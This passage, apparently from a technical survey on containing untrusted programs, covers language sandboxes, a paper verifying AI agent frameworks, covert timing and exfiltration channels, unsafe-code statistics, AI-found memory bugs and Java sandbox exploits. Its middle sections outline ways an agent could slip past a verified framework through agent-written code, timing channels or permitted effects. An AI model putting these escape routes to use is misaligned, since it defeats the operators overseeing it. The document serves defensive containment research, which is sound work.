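- `new File(name)` turns any string into access to the file with that name. Joe-E forbids it.
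- `getParentFile()` returns the directory that contains a file. By calling it repeatedly, a program with access to one file could reach the whole disk, so Joe-E forbids this too.
- `new File(dir, child)` looks harmless, because it finds a file inside a directory that the program already holds. But if `dir` is `null`, Java treats `child` as a path from the root of the disk. Joe-E forbids the constructor and supplies a replacement that rejects `null`.

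The rest of Java required further rules. Global variables may hold only immutable data, because otherwise one module could store a connection in a variable and another could use it. Programs cannot define native methods, which can do anything, or use reflection to access an object's private fields. Exceptions must also be immutable. Otherwise, a helper that failed while using a connection could put the connection in its exception, and code that was not meant to have the connection might catch the exception.

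Joe-E also stops programs from catching errors such as running out of memory, which Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues describe as a leak in Java's isolation. Mettler and colleagues meant this rule to prevent a different attack, in which a hostile caller uses up the memory while another object is halfway through an update, catches the error and exploits the inconsistent state.

Taming depends on fallible human judgement. A 2002 security review of DarpaBrowser, which used E, found that E's designers had inadvertently allowed several methods that broke the rules. Mettler and colleagues tried to be more cautious but admitted that they might have made similar mistakes, and called taming a substantial weakness. Any ordinary Java code in the same application also keeps all its powers. Their largest example, a web server called Waterken, had about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of Java, and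 a reviewer has to trust the Java.

Haskell's types show what kinds of effects a function can have, whereas Joe-E's references determine which particular files or connections it can use. Scala's capture checking combines the two approaches by recording in types which capabilities a value holds. In all these languages, proving that a program cannot reach the network depends on someone having classified the library functions correctly.

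### A theorem for every action an AI could choose

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied a similar idea to AI agents. They verified the agentic framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading files or calling tools, without assuming anything about the model's training, abilities or intentions. They represented the model in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks proofs about programs, as a method with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. The verifier must then show that the framework behaves correctly for every value of that type.

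The theorem compares an abstract specification M with a model I of how the framework operates. Both consist of states and steps. In each step, the system starts in state s, receives action a from the AI, emits event e and moves to state s′. An event is either an effect on the outside world or a record that the framework refused the action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true of the steps that the operator permits.

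Moon and Varshney require proofs of two things:

1. Every step of M satisfies its policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
2. I refines M. Their starting states correspond, and whenever I takes a step from a state that corresponds to one of M's, M can take a matching step. The matching step has the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state. If M's step satisfies M's policy, I's step must satisfy I's policy.

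Every step of I therefore satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The proof follows I step by step from its starting state. Each step of I matches a step of M that is permitted, so I's step is permitted too. To keep an agent off the network, an operator could choose a policy that is false for every event that sends or receives network data. But because the policy applies to one step at a time, it has the limit that Schneider and colleagues proved for monitors, and cannot in general protect a secret.

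Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, and used an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy let the agent read files only inside a chosen directory, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny accepted all the final versions, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework. Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the resulting program recorded only permitted events.

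A correct proof can be worthless if the property it proves is trivially true. In one experiment, Moon and Varshney applied a standard safety template to an agent it did not fit, and let the language model see the agent's code while it wrote the safety property. The model left one of the template's fields empty, so a rule about every item recorded in that field was trivially true. The specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and Dafny verified it. So a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the intended restriction.

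### Effect exclusivity

The theorem covers only the events in the model. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney add a condition they call effect exclusivity. Every externally visible effect available to the agent must pass through the verified interface and correspond to a modelled event. Direct Python calls, native libraries, ambient access to files or the network, bugs in the runtime or kernel, and hardware faults can all violate this condition.

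PocketFlow's verified code runs in Python, where any code in the process can import `socket`. This may not matter if a parser converts everything the model writes into an `Action`, because the model then has no way to run an import statement. But if a permitted tool runs Python written by the agent, the framework checks that the agent may use the tool and records the call, but it doesn't record a network event when the agent's code opens a connection. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover that connection. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this, writing that exposing a general-purpose shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", so the guarantee becomes only as strong as the restrictions on the shell.

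Nobody can establish effect exclusivity from the framework's source alone, because the claim covers everything else on the machine that the agent can influence. A language can establish part of it. For example, if the tool accepts only Joe-E programs, each program can affect the outside world only through objects that the framework passes to it. Similarly, code compiled to WebAssembly can call only the outside functions that its host supplies as imports. These restrictions depend on the compiler, runtime and approved libraries working correctly.

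The operating system can establish another part by denying the process network access, whatever code it runs. But an agentic framework usually needs a connection to reach the model, and if the tool runs in the same process, the kernel cannot block one without blocking the other. The operator can put the tool in a separate process and block its connections, or rely on the language to keep the two apart. Moon and Varshney recommend using a sandbox as well as verification. That seems right, although their guarantee about deployed systems then depends on a sandbox they have not verified.

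### Communication without network access

A program that cannot open a connection may still be able to communicate. Suppose a pure function receives a four-digit PIN and repeats a pointless calculation a number of times proportional to the PIN before it returns. Anyone who can time the call accurately enough learns the PIN, even though the function has the right type, holds no capabilities and causes no forbidden event. A pure Haskell function can send information this way, but it cannot measure how long other programs take, because reading a clock is an effect.

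None of the three projects closes this covert channel. Terei and colleagues accept that a pure function may run forever, and the only protection they know of against code that uses up the processor or memory is an operating-system limit. Mettler and colleagues deliberately place no limit on computation. Moon and Varshney exclude timing and side channels from their model. An operator can reduce the leak by returning every answer after the same delay, if observers cannot also see how busy the machine is.

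Programs can also communicate through effects that the operator has permitted. Suppose a host lets a plug-in write to one directory, and a backup service copies that directory to a server. The plug-in makes no network call and the backup service works as intended, but together they send the plug-in's data to another machine. Similarly, a program can return a web page with data in the address of an image. When somebody opens the page, the browser requests the image and sends the data with the request. Lampson's rule of transitivity, applied strictly, would require the operator to confine every untrusted program that later reads the output, which is far more than any of these proofs cover.

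Information-flow control addresses part of the problem by labelling data and restricting where the labelled data may go. Terei and colleagues intended Safe Haskell as a foundation for such systems, including the Haskell library LIO. Mettler and colleagues consider information-flow control better suited to tracking data, and capabilities better suited to limiting effects. Labels protect data only within the system that enforces them, so a backup service that ignores the labels will copy the data regardless.

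### Whether to trust the language or the kernel

In April 2021, Haskell programmers argued about whether a secure language is worth the effort when an operating-system sandbox can restrict a program's system calls. The sandbox's advocate pointed out that machine code has no types, so a language's guarantee is only as good as its compiler and runtime, and basically every language has holes. The system-call interface is large, but it changes little, and each call is simple compared with the software built on top of it. Developers can build a sandbox once and use it for every language, and the sandbox can refuse any doubtful request.

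The opponent replied that system calls are more complicated than they look. Opening a file can work differently on different types of file system, and an operation that is indivisible on a local disk may not be on a network drive. Operating systems are also far more complex than language runtimes. Checking a program's types once they are known is about as easy as checking a proof in elementary logic, though inferring them is complicated. New sandboxes may be strict, but users soon demand features, and adding those features introduces bugs. The opponent had seen this happen in Java's virtual machine.

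They also disagreed about preventing data theft. The opponent argued that a system-call sandbox can never prevent it, because data can leave through too many channels, but that a language with the right rules could keep passwords from leaving a program. The opponent still wanted both kinds of protection, because a language's restrictions fail as soon as programs can make arbitrary system calls or link arbitrary libraries.

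If the aim is only to keep a whole process off the network, the case for a sandbox is stronger. The operator can block every connection without understanding the details of file systems, and the block also applies to native code. But if the program needs some network access, the kernel cannot distinguish an outgoing message that contains a password from one that contains the data the program is supposed to send. A language can make that distinction, but only if it tracks how information flows, which Haskell's `IO` type alone does not do.

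In the later forum thread, one participant argued that Safe Haskell gave no real protection without a verified compiler, and preferred an outer sandbox independent of Haskell. Another valued Safe Haskell as a way to reduce the trust that programmers place in downloaded libraries. Programmers may never have time to inspect these libraries, most of which need no network access.

TryHaskell is a website that has evaluated strangers' Haskell expressions since 2010. According to its operator, the site imports only pure modules and also runs each evaluation in a new process, with tight limits on time and memory, on a deliberately weak computer. The operator says this makes malicious behaviour "hard (not impossible)", and would now build the site with WebAssembly, so that each program runs in the visitor's own browser and the server only has to compile it safely.

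## Surveys of unsafe code and records of vulnerabilities

The arguments about Safe Haskell's types, Joe-E's references and Moon and Varshney's verified framework all rest on the assumption that nothing in the same process corrupts memory. Almost every real program includes code that no compiler has checked for this. The safety of the assumption depends on how much unchecked code there is, how often it corrupts memory, and whether a malicious author can make it do so.

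### How one memory error affects a whole process

A safe language stores part of its protection as ordinary data. Each bounds check on a resizable array reads the array's length from memory. A private field is an ordinary memory location that the compiler prevents other modules from naming. A capability is usually an address. The compiler ensures that checked code never changes these values improperly, but the processor treats them like the rest of the process's data.

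Unchecked code can overwrite the data that safe code's checks rely on when both share an address space. Suppose a C library writes past the end of a buffer and changes the stored length of an array that belongs to the safe part of the program. Later bounds checks use the wrong length, so they pass when they should fail. The safe code is still well typed, but it now reads and writes outside the array. *Fast Summary-based Whole-program Analysis to Identify Unsafe Memory Accesses in Rust* (2023) explains that an error in unsafe Rust can corrupt a program's state arbitrarily, which leads to memory errors in the safe part as well.

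Many memory errors only crash the program or damage data it never uses again, but after a memory error the operator can't predict the program's behaviour from its source.

Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, give an example from `ssh2`, a Rust package that wraps a C library for encrypted remote login. One of its functions returns text stored in a buffer belonging to the C library, which releases the buffer the next time the program calls the function. The wrapper's declared types wrongly omit this rule, so the compiler, though it checks them correctly, allows the program to keep using the old text. A program can therefore read freed memory even if it contains no unsafe code and begins with a directive that forbids any.

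### Programs that mix languages

Developers often add a safe language to an existing C or C++ program one component at a time. *Cross-Language Attacks* (Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi, 2022) showed that the resulting program can be less secure than one written entirely in either language.

The weakness comes from two defences that rely on different assumptions. Rust and Go prevent memory corruption. C and C++ can't, so developers often harden programs written in them with control-flow integrity, which checks an address stored in memory before the program jumps to it. Memory can still be corrupted, but the check is meant to stop the program from jumping somewhere it should never go. Rust doesn't use this check because nothing could have corrupted the address in a program that is entirely memory-safe.

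In a mixed program, an error in the C code can corrupt an address that only the Rust code uses. The C code depends on a later check to catch the corruption, but the Rust code omits that check because it depends on there being no corruption. Mergendahl and colleagues found similar conflicts in memory management, where C code can free an object that Rust code still owns. Even if the two sides never call each other, an error in a C thread can damage data that a Rust thread in the same process is using.

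They then analysed Firefox, a large program that combines Rust with C and C++, and counted how often the conditions necessary for an attack occurred. They found that opportunities for attack were common, but they did not try to build working attacks or show that anyone had exploited these opportunities. They also warn that Go can include C code during compilation without telling the programmer.

"Cross-Language Attacks" concludes that gradual adoption of safe languages can harm security unless developers take extreme care. Android's security nevertheless improved, at least on average, as its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell steeply during years when it used both Rust and C++. Both findings can hold because a mixed program can contain far fewer errors while each remaining error gets past more of the defences. For containment, developers should therefore move C libraries into a separate process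 or harden the safe code as if it might fail.

### Unsafe code in Rust packages

Rust makes unsafe code easy to count because programmers have to mark it with the keyword `unsafe`. Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, compiled 15,097 packages, about 81% of those in Rust's public registry in September 2018. Of these, 29% used the keyword themselves, and another 38% did not but depended on a package that did. Only 27% had no unsafe code in either the package itself or its dependencies.

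A package may depend on unsafe code without ever running it, so Evans and colleagues also traced function calls backwards from every function with an unsafe block. Some calls could lead to any of several functions, depending on the objects involved, so the researchers ran the analysis twice, once assuming the worst about these calls and once assuming the best. Between 45% and 54% of packages consisted entirely of functions that could never reach unsafe code. These figures overstate the true share because the analysis treated Rust's standard library as completely safe.

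Three later counts used larger samples. Reid's *How do programmers use unsafe Rust?* summarises a 2020 study by Astrauskas and colleagues, who queried every package in the registry. *Fearless Unsafe* (2024) reports a search of the latest version of each package in January 2023. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* gives figures for May 2024 that exclude about 18,000 packages with no significant code.

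| Survey | Packages | Date | Use unsafe code directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, all packages | 15,097 | September 2018 | 29% |
| Evans and colleagues, most downloaded | 473 | September 2018 | 52.5% |
| Astrauskas and colleagues, from Reid | over 31,000 | published 2020 | 25% |
| *Fearless Unsafe* | 103,516 | January 2023 | 21% |
| Rust Foundation | about 127,000 | May 2024 | 19% |

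The share of packages that use unsafe code seems to have fallen by a third, but the methods differ and the registry grew enormously, so the newer packages may be of kinds that rarely need it. The number of packages that use it rose from roughly 4,400 to 24,362. The figure for the most downloaded packages matters more for containment, because an author who can import any popular package will draw on these. About half of them contain unsafe code, often because they provide fast data structures or access to the operating system.

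The surveys disagree about what unsafe code is used for. Evans and colleagues found that 65% of calls to unsafe functions went to other Rust functions and 22.5% to C. The Rust Foundation says that most uses are calls into C, C++ or other foreign code, and that the heaviest user is a package for calling Windows. That package could account for some of the difference. If the foundation is right, the counts leave out most of the code an operator has to trust, because one line of Rust marked unsafe may call into hundreds of thousands of lines of C.

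A count of packages that contain unsafe code also doesn't distinguish a package with one careful unsafe block from a package with a thousand careless ones. More than 90% of the packages in the 2018 sample had fewer than ten unsafe blocks, few enough for a patient expert to read. A directive that forbids unsafe code isn't fully reliable either. Evans and colleagues found a library that included one and then overrode it for individual functions.

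### Java, Go and machine-learning libraries

Java's `sun.misc.Unsafe` class, which was intended for the standard library's own use, can read and write memory without checks. In 2015, Mastrangelo and colleagues searched 86,479 compiled Java archives for the class (*Use at Your Own Risk*) and found that a quarter depended on third-party code that used it, mostly without the knowledge of the archives' developers. Java's developers are now removing the class's memory operations in stages, and since version 24 Java has printed a warning when a program uses them. The 2015 count doesn't include native methods, which can also bypass Java's checks.

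Go's equivalent is a package named `unsafe`. Lauinger and colleagues examined the 500 most popular Go projects on GitHub in 2020. Among those that used Go's module system, 38% contained unsafe code and 91% contained it or depended on something that did. Costa and colleagues studied 2,438 popular projects and found that 24% had unsafe code of their own. They reported that programmers used it mainly to communicate with the operating system or with C code, or to make programs faster.

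These percentages aren't comparable across languages, because one study counted compiled archives from a public repository and the others counted popular projects. But in all three languages, Rust included, unsafe code reaches many programs through their dependencies, whether or not the programs' own authors write any.

Machine-learning frameworks depend on unsafe code far more heavily. When a Python programmer multiplies two matrices in PyTorch, Python does almost none of the work. The call goes to a large C++ library, which chooses an implementation for the available hardware. On an Nvidia graphics processor, that implementation is usually code in CUDA, a dialect of C++, or a routine from one of Nvidia's closed-source libraries. Neither C++ nor CUDA adds bounds checks automatically. Nvidia's driver then passes the work to the device, and part of the driver runs in the operating-system kernel,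 where an error can affect every process on the machine.

Rewriting the Python part in Rust would not change much, because Rust's bindings to PyTorch call the same C++ library. To run a modern AI system entirely in checked code, a researcher would have to replace the numerical libraries, the GPU code and the driver. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that Torch7 and Theano had C components, and the frameworks that replaced them have the same structure.

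### Errors beneath safe interfaces

The surveys show where memory errors could occur, and several projects have searched for actual errors. Georgia Tech reports that its researchers built Rudra, a tool that scans source code for known error patterns, and ran it on 43,000 Rust packages. Rudra found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, including two in the standard library.

Pattern matching works less well when the mistake concerns a rule that exists only in a C library. For *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024), McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich ran Rust packages' existing tests in an interpreter that follows execution into the foreign code. They reported 46 instances of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 libraries. (Behaviour is undefined when the language sets no rules for what happens next.) Three were in libraries with more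 than 10,000 downloads a day, and one was in a library that the Rust Project maintained. However, a package's tests usually call it in the ways its developers had in mind, so they miss errors that only unusual calls would trigger.

Momeu and Sen used AI agents to supply the unusual callers. The agents read each Rust wrapper together with the C or C++ code beneath it, looked for rules that the wrapper failed to enforce, and wrote programs to break them. Tools that detect memory errors then confirmed most of the results. In 16 widely used packages, including those for OpenSSL, SQLite and Google's V8 JavaScript engine, the agents found 225 bugs that cause undefined behaviour. All but 23 were triggered by programs that contained no unsafe code. Every package except `mio`, which handles input and output, had at least one such bug.

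The two researchers reported 83 findings to the packages' maintainers, who have so far fixed 26 and rejected none. A typical audit cost $44. The researchers chose packages that wrap foreign code, so the results are weak evidence about the average Rust package. But other software relies on these packages, and several have hundreds of millions of downloads.

In *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, Bae (2026) used an AI-powered scanner to find several memory errors in the library, some of which a program can trigger from entirely safe code. Bae attributes them to unsafe code whose safety wrongly depended on other code not failing partway through an operation, on user-supplied implementations being correct, or on the underlying system behaving as expected. The dependence on user-supplied implementations is particularly relevant to containment, because an untrusted author supplies them.

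This weakens the option of restricting an author to the standard library. Researchers are trying to verify that library, as RustBelt did for simplified versions of a few of its components. It has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026). *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that participants have checked 989 functions against formal contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees. Many of the remaining functions contain no unsafe code and need no such proof, so the project is further along than the fraction suggests. Generic functions and multithreaded code, which make up much of the standard library, are still hard for the tools to verify.

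### Vulnerability records

For years, memory errors made up most of the serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs. Microsoft reported in 2019 that they accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. Chromium's developers found that memory errors made up about the same share of their browser's high-severity security bugs, and that half of these errors came from using memory after releasing it.

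Memory-safety bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android*, published on Google's security blog in November 2025, puts the share for that year below 20%. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't fall only because other kinds of bugs became more common. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone, since older code tends to have fewer undiscovered vulnerabilities.

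Vander Stoep also estimates the density of vulnerabilities. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single bug, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. Finding one bug is statistically compatible with an expected number as high as about 5.6, which would still make Rust's density roughly 900 times lower. A more serious problem with the comparison is that people have searched the C and C++ code for much longer.

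About 4% of the Rust lines, or around 200,000, are in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they alone should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that reviewers pay unsafe blocks extra attention and that the compiler still makes most of its usual checks inside them.

The one bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. Google fixed it before any public release. It would not have been exploitable on devices with Android's default memory allocator. That allocator places inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory, so an overflow crashes the program instead of silently damaging its data. This protection is independent of the language and works equally well for C.

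In December 2025, Linux's maintainers recorded the first vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code, in a Rust version of Binder, the driver that Android's processes use to communicate. An unsafe operation removed an item from a list, which was safe only if no other thread could be changing the item's links at the same time. Safe code elsewhere in the driver broke this condition by moving the list's items and releasing the lock too early. The known consequence was a crash. On the same day, the maintainers published 159 vulnerabilities in the kernel's C code, though Linux contains far more C than Rust.

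The Binder bug shows that the 4% figure understates how much code needs checking. The unsafe line was correct only if the safe code around it used the lock correctly, and the developers fixed the bug by changing the safe code. Momeu and Sen later found 11 more cases of undefined behaviour in the interfaces that Linux provides for drivers written in Rust. Each case occurs only if a driver uses the interface in a particular way, and Momeu and Sen have not shown that an ordinary program could trigger any of them.

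### A memory error in a virtual machine monitor

A virtual machine monitor runs several complete operating systems on one computer and keeps them apart. Cloud companies use these monitors to separate customers who may be hostile to each other. Writing a monitor in a memory-safe language combines this strong isolation with protection against memory errors in the monitor itself.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a memory error in a monitor of this kind. The error let a malicious guest write out of bounds in the host process's memory. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers gave the model a program's source code in a container without internet access and asked it, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a vulnerability. They did not name the monitor because its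 developers had not yet fixed the error.

The error was in an unsafe operation. Carlini and colleagues write that "programs in memory-safe languages aren't always memory safe", and point to Rust's `unsafe`, Java's `Unsafe` class and native interface, and Python's `ctypes` module, which gives direct access to memory. They consider such operations unavoidable in a virtual machine monitor because it has to work with hardware that uses only addresses.

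Mythos Preview failed to produce a working exploit. A guest could easily have used the error to crash the host process, and the researchers thought it might conceivably be useful as part of a longer attack. The model could write exploits in other settings. In another test, it turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times, although that test left out the browser's process sandbox. The result for the monitor is therefore some evidence that an isolated memory error in mostly safe code is hard to exploit, but it concerns one bug and one model, at a time when models were improving quickly.

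On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Amazon's cloud division disclosed an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, its virtual machine monitor written in Rust, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a guest with administrator rights could crash the monitor or potentially run code on the host, though running code required further conditions. The affected component was off by default, and no AWS service was vulnerable. Neither company's announcement connects the two bugs, so it is unclear whether they are the same.

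### Ordinary bugs and hostile programs

Nearly all these records concern mistakes by honest developers, which an attacker may be able to trigger by sending the program hostile data. An attacker who sends a hostile image file, for example, can influence only what an existing decoder does with it. In the containment problem, the attacker writes the program and can choose which libraries to call, in what order, with what arguments and from how many threads.

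Momeu and Sen caution that a soundness bug is not necessarily exploitable, because most of the bugs they report need a program that misuses a library in a specific way. That is reassuring for a company whose own staff write its programs, since they have no reason to write such a program. An operator who accepts programs from an untrusted author should assume that the author will write one.

The density of vulnerabilities also matters less when the attacker can write arbitrary programs. If a code base has a thousand times fewer errors, developers have a thousand times less to repair, and attackers who must find a bug that hostile data can reach will often fail. But for an author who can write arbitrary programs, one usable error is still enough. Going from a thousand errors to one is a huge improvement for Android's users, but a program may still escape through the one that remains. Having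 fewer errors does make a usable one harder to find, and it leaves the author fewer to combine when no single error is enough.

Some flaws in a language's guarantees hardly appear in vulnerability records. In October 2026, somebody reported a flaw in the part of Rust's compiler that checks lifetimes, which allows safe code to read freed memory. It is separate from the one that has been open since 2015. Owen (2026) reports in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that the Rust Project considers the flaw 11 years old and high priority, but believes that only deliberately malicious code would exploit it. A count of ordinary vulnerabilities during those 11 years would have put the danger at zero, which would have been accurate for honest programs but a serious underestimate for hostile ones.

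The number of known bugs also depends on how people search. Rudra found 264 bugs in 43,000 packages, while the agents found 225 in 16. The rates aren't directly comparable because the agents' packages were unusually likely to contain errors, but a clean record in 2021 was clearly weak evidence that a package was sound. Cheap audits help defenders first if they run them before attackers do and fix what they find. An untrusted author with access to a similar model could run the same audits and keep the results private.

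Memory errors are also only part of the problem. *Does Safe == Secure?* analyses 135 security advisories from 2021 to 2025 about safe Rust code, and finds causes such as inadequate checks on input and misuse of other libraries. A report that Openwall (2026) published on AI-assisted audits of Rust packages lists soundness bugs, crashes, ordinary logic errors and inputs that make a program extremely slow. If a host function meant to allow access to one directory checks the path wrongly, a contained program can reach files outside that directory without corrupting memory.

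This evidence shows fairly clearly that a determined author could find a usable memory error in popular libraries. It shows much less about how often such an author could use the error to take control of the process. In the CrabbyAVIF and virtual machine monitor cases, the error was real but nobody gained that control. There is no published systematic count of how many soundness bugs in safe Rust lead to a full escape.

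### Whether memory safety can replace a sandbox

Chromium's developers have a policy, the Rule of Two, for deciding when code needs a sandbox. It lists three properties and forbids any piece of code from having all of them:

- it processes input from an untrustworthy source;
- its authors wrote it in an unsafe language;
- it runs with high privilege.

A C++ decoder for images from the web processes untrusted input in an unsafe language, so Chromium's Rule of Two requires it to run in a process with few privileges. Developers can avoid this restriction by writing the decoder in a safe language. Vander Stoep reports that Chromium has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, which makes it easier to follow the rule when handling web data.

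The rule therefore accepts a safe language in place of a sandbox, but only for code that Chromium's own developers wrote and reviewed. Suppose an operator applies it to an interpreter that runs programs from strangers, which are about as untrustworthy as input can be. Python's usual interpreter, which is mostly C, would have to run with low privilege, but an interpreter written in Rust would satisfy the rule even with full access to the machine. That seems too permissive, because a program can exercise an interpreter in far more ways than a picture can exercise a decoder, and a single logic error in the interpreter would give the program all of the interpreter's privileges.

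In *The impact of memory safety on sandboxing* (2024), Gaynor asked how much of a browser's sandbox would still be worthwhile if the software around it were memory-safe. Gaynor distinguishes two purposes of a sandbox. The first is to remove powers that a process should never have, such as reading the user's files. The second is to reduce the attack surface, which is the amount of privileged code that a compromised process can reach and perhaps exploit. For example, a browser may block a system call that is harmless in itself because the kernel's implementation might contain a bug.

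Gaynor's main example is a system function that plays MP3 files. Browsers let users mute individual tabs, so in principle the process that displays a web page should have to go through a more privileged process to play a sound. The main danger, however, is that an attacker might use a malformed file to exploit a bug in the function and take control of something more powerful. Few attackers would take over a browser just to play sounds. If developers could be confident that the function had no such bug, they could let the web page's process call it directly instead of building a complicated intermediary, which might have bugs of its own.

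Memory safety alone doesn't justify that confidence. Gaynor uses the common estimate that memory errors cause 70% of vulnerabilities, and considers the remaining 30% too great a risk to justify changing a browser's sandbox. The essay leaves open whether some interfaces are so simple that nearly all their vulnerabilities would be memory errors. An interface that never handles file paths might be one, though Gaynor has no data on this. Gaynor sees strong reasons to keep restricting access to kernels and system services as long as they use unsafe languages.

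Even at best, memory safety would replace only the part of a sandbox that protects other software from being exploited. There would still be reason for the kernel to block an untrusted program's network connections, because a perfectly written network function would send the data that a hostile program gave it.

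## Histories of sandboxes built into Java, JavaScript, Python and Lua

Programmers have run untrusted code inside language runtimes since the 1990s, so language-based containment has long been tested in practice. The best-known sandboxes for Java, JavaScript, Python and Lua kept trusted and untrusted code in one process and relied on the language to separate them. Attackers and researchers found ways to escape most of these sandboxes. Some escapes exploited memory errors, but many began with a library function or a new language feature that gave untrusted code more power than intended.

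### How Java's sandbox worked

When Java appeared in 1996, web pages could include applets, small programs that a visitor's browser downloaded and ran. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a proposal to retire part of Java's sandbox, explains that the sandbox was originally meant to deny applets access to resources such as the file system or the network. Applets could still connect to the server they came from.

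An applet arrived as bytecode, the instruction format that Java's compiler produces and the Java Virtual Machine runs. A hostile author could write bytecode directly, so the virtual machine first ran a bytecode verifier. The verifier goes through each method's instructions, tracks the type of every value, and rejects a method that might, for instance, use an integer as a reference to an object. This repeats the type check that the author's compiler should have made, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the author.

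Java used class loaders and a component called the Security Manager to control which files a program could open, since the verifier did not check this. Class loaders brought code into the virtual machine and gave each class a set of permissions. Classes from Java's own library received every permission, and classes from an applet received very few. Before a library method did anything sensitive, it called the Security Manager to check whether the operation was allowed.

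The Security Manager couldn't simply check the permissions of the method that asked, because that method always belonged to the trusted library. It needed to know who had called the library. It found out by stack inspection, which examines the list of methods that have started and not yet finished. Let c₁ be the method that requests the check, c₂ the method that called c₁, and so on back to cₙ, where the program began. If P(c) is the set of permissions belonging to the class of c, the Security Manager granted permission p only if

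> p ∈ P(c₁) ∩ P(c₂) ∩ … ∩ P(cₙ).

One untrusted method anywhere in the chain was enough to block the request.

This rule is too strict for some harmless requests. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486* gives the example of a program that asks for the local time. Java has to read its own time-zone file to answer, so the request would fail if the program had no permission to read files. A library method could therefore call `doPrivileged` to stop the inspection at that method. If cₖ made the call, only the methods from c₁ to cₖ needed the permission. Library developers who used `doPrivileged` were promising that no caller could misuse the operation, much as with the `Trustworthy` label in Safe Haskell.

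Java's sandbox depended on type safety. The virtual machine kept a reference to the active Security Manager in a private field, and the library skipped its checks when that field was empty. A program that broke type safety could clear the field and switch off the whole sandbox.

### What Java exploits had in common

In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits for vulnerabilities recorded between 2003 and 2013. They tested each exploit, cut it down to the code it needed and merged duplicates, which left 61. Of these, 56 escaped the sandbox completely, three revealed information and two only disrupted the machine.

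The researchers identified nine weaknesses. Most exploits combined several of them.

| Weakness | What untrusted code did | Exploits (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of restricted classes | Used classes reserved for the library's internal work | 32 |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | Loaded classes that should have been out of reach | 31 |
| Unauthorised definition of privileged classes | Introduced a class of its own with full permissions | 31 |
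| Reflective access to methods and fields | Reached private parts of the library through reflection | 28 |
| Confused deputies | Got a trusted class to make a call on its behalf | 22 |
| Caller sensitivity | Took advantage of methods that look only at their immediate caller | 22 |
| MethodHandles | Used a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Serialisation and type confusion | Rebuilt stored objects in states they could not normally have, or passed off one type as another | 9 |
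| Privileged code execution | Ran code that passed every permission check | 7 |

Some exploits combined confused deputies with caller-sensitive methods, which are library methods that examined only their immediate caller instead of the whole stack. If untrusted code could get a trusted library class to call such a method, the method skipped its check. Holzinger and colleagues don't count caller-sensitive methods as vulnerabilities, because they behaved as their designers intended. But these methods let attackers use many otherwise harmless library functions to escape the sandbox. Changing or replacing them would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits.

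The study sorts the exploits into three categories. Twenty-eight were single-step attacks, which needed only one vulnerability. Another 31 were restricted-class attacks, which combined several weaknesses to obtain and use an internal library class. The remaining two were information-hiding attacks, which broke the rules that keep private fields private.

Java protected its restricted classes mainly by keeping references to them away from untrusted code, with no further check once a program had a reference. The number of restricted packages grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 version of Java 8. Holzinger and colleagues call this a dangerous trend and would have preferred ordinary permission checks. Object-capability languages also depend on controlling references, but the Java exploits are weak evidence against them, since Joe-E forbids much of the reflection and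 global state that made references easy to obtain in Java.

Only four of the exploits involved type confusion, in which the runtime treats an object as if it had a different type. This suggests that the type system itself seldom failed. However, the study classifies vulnerabilities by what they let an attacker do, so it doesn't show how many started with a memory error in the runtime's native code. One research company, Security Explorations, also supplied 52 of the original 87 exploits, and researchers with other interests might have found a different mix.

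Fixes to Java's sandbox often blocked one method of attack without removing the underlying flaw. An exploit for a 2013 vulnerability in Java 7 needed only minor changes to work on Java 8 update 74. Holzinger and colleagues suspect that Java's vendors had lost track of how the sandbox's parts were meant to work together. The sandbox had more than a dozen security mechanisms, and almost none of their designers were still in charge.

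### Why Java's developers retired the Security Manager

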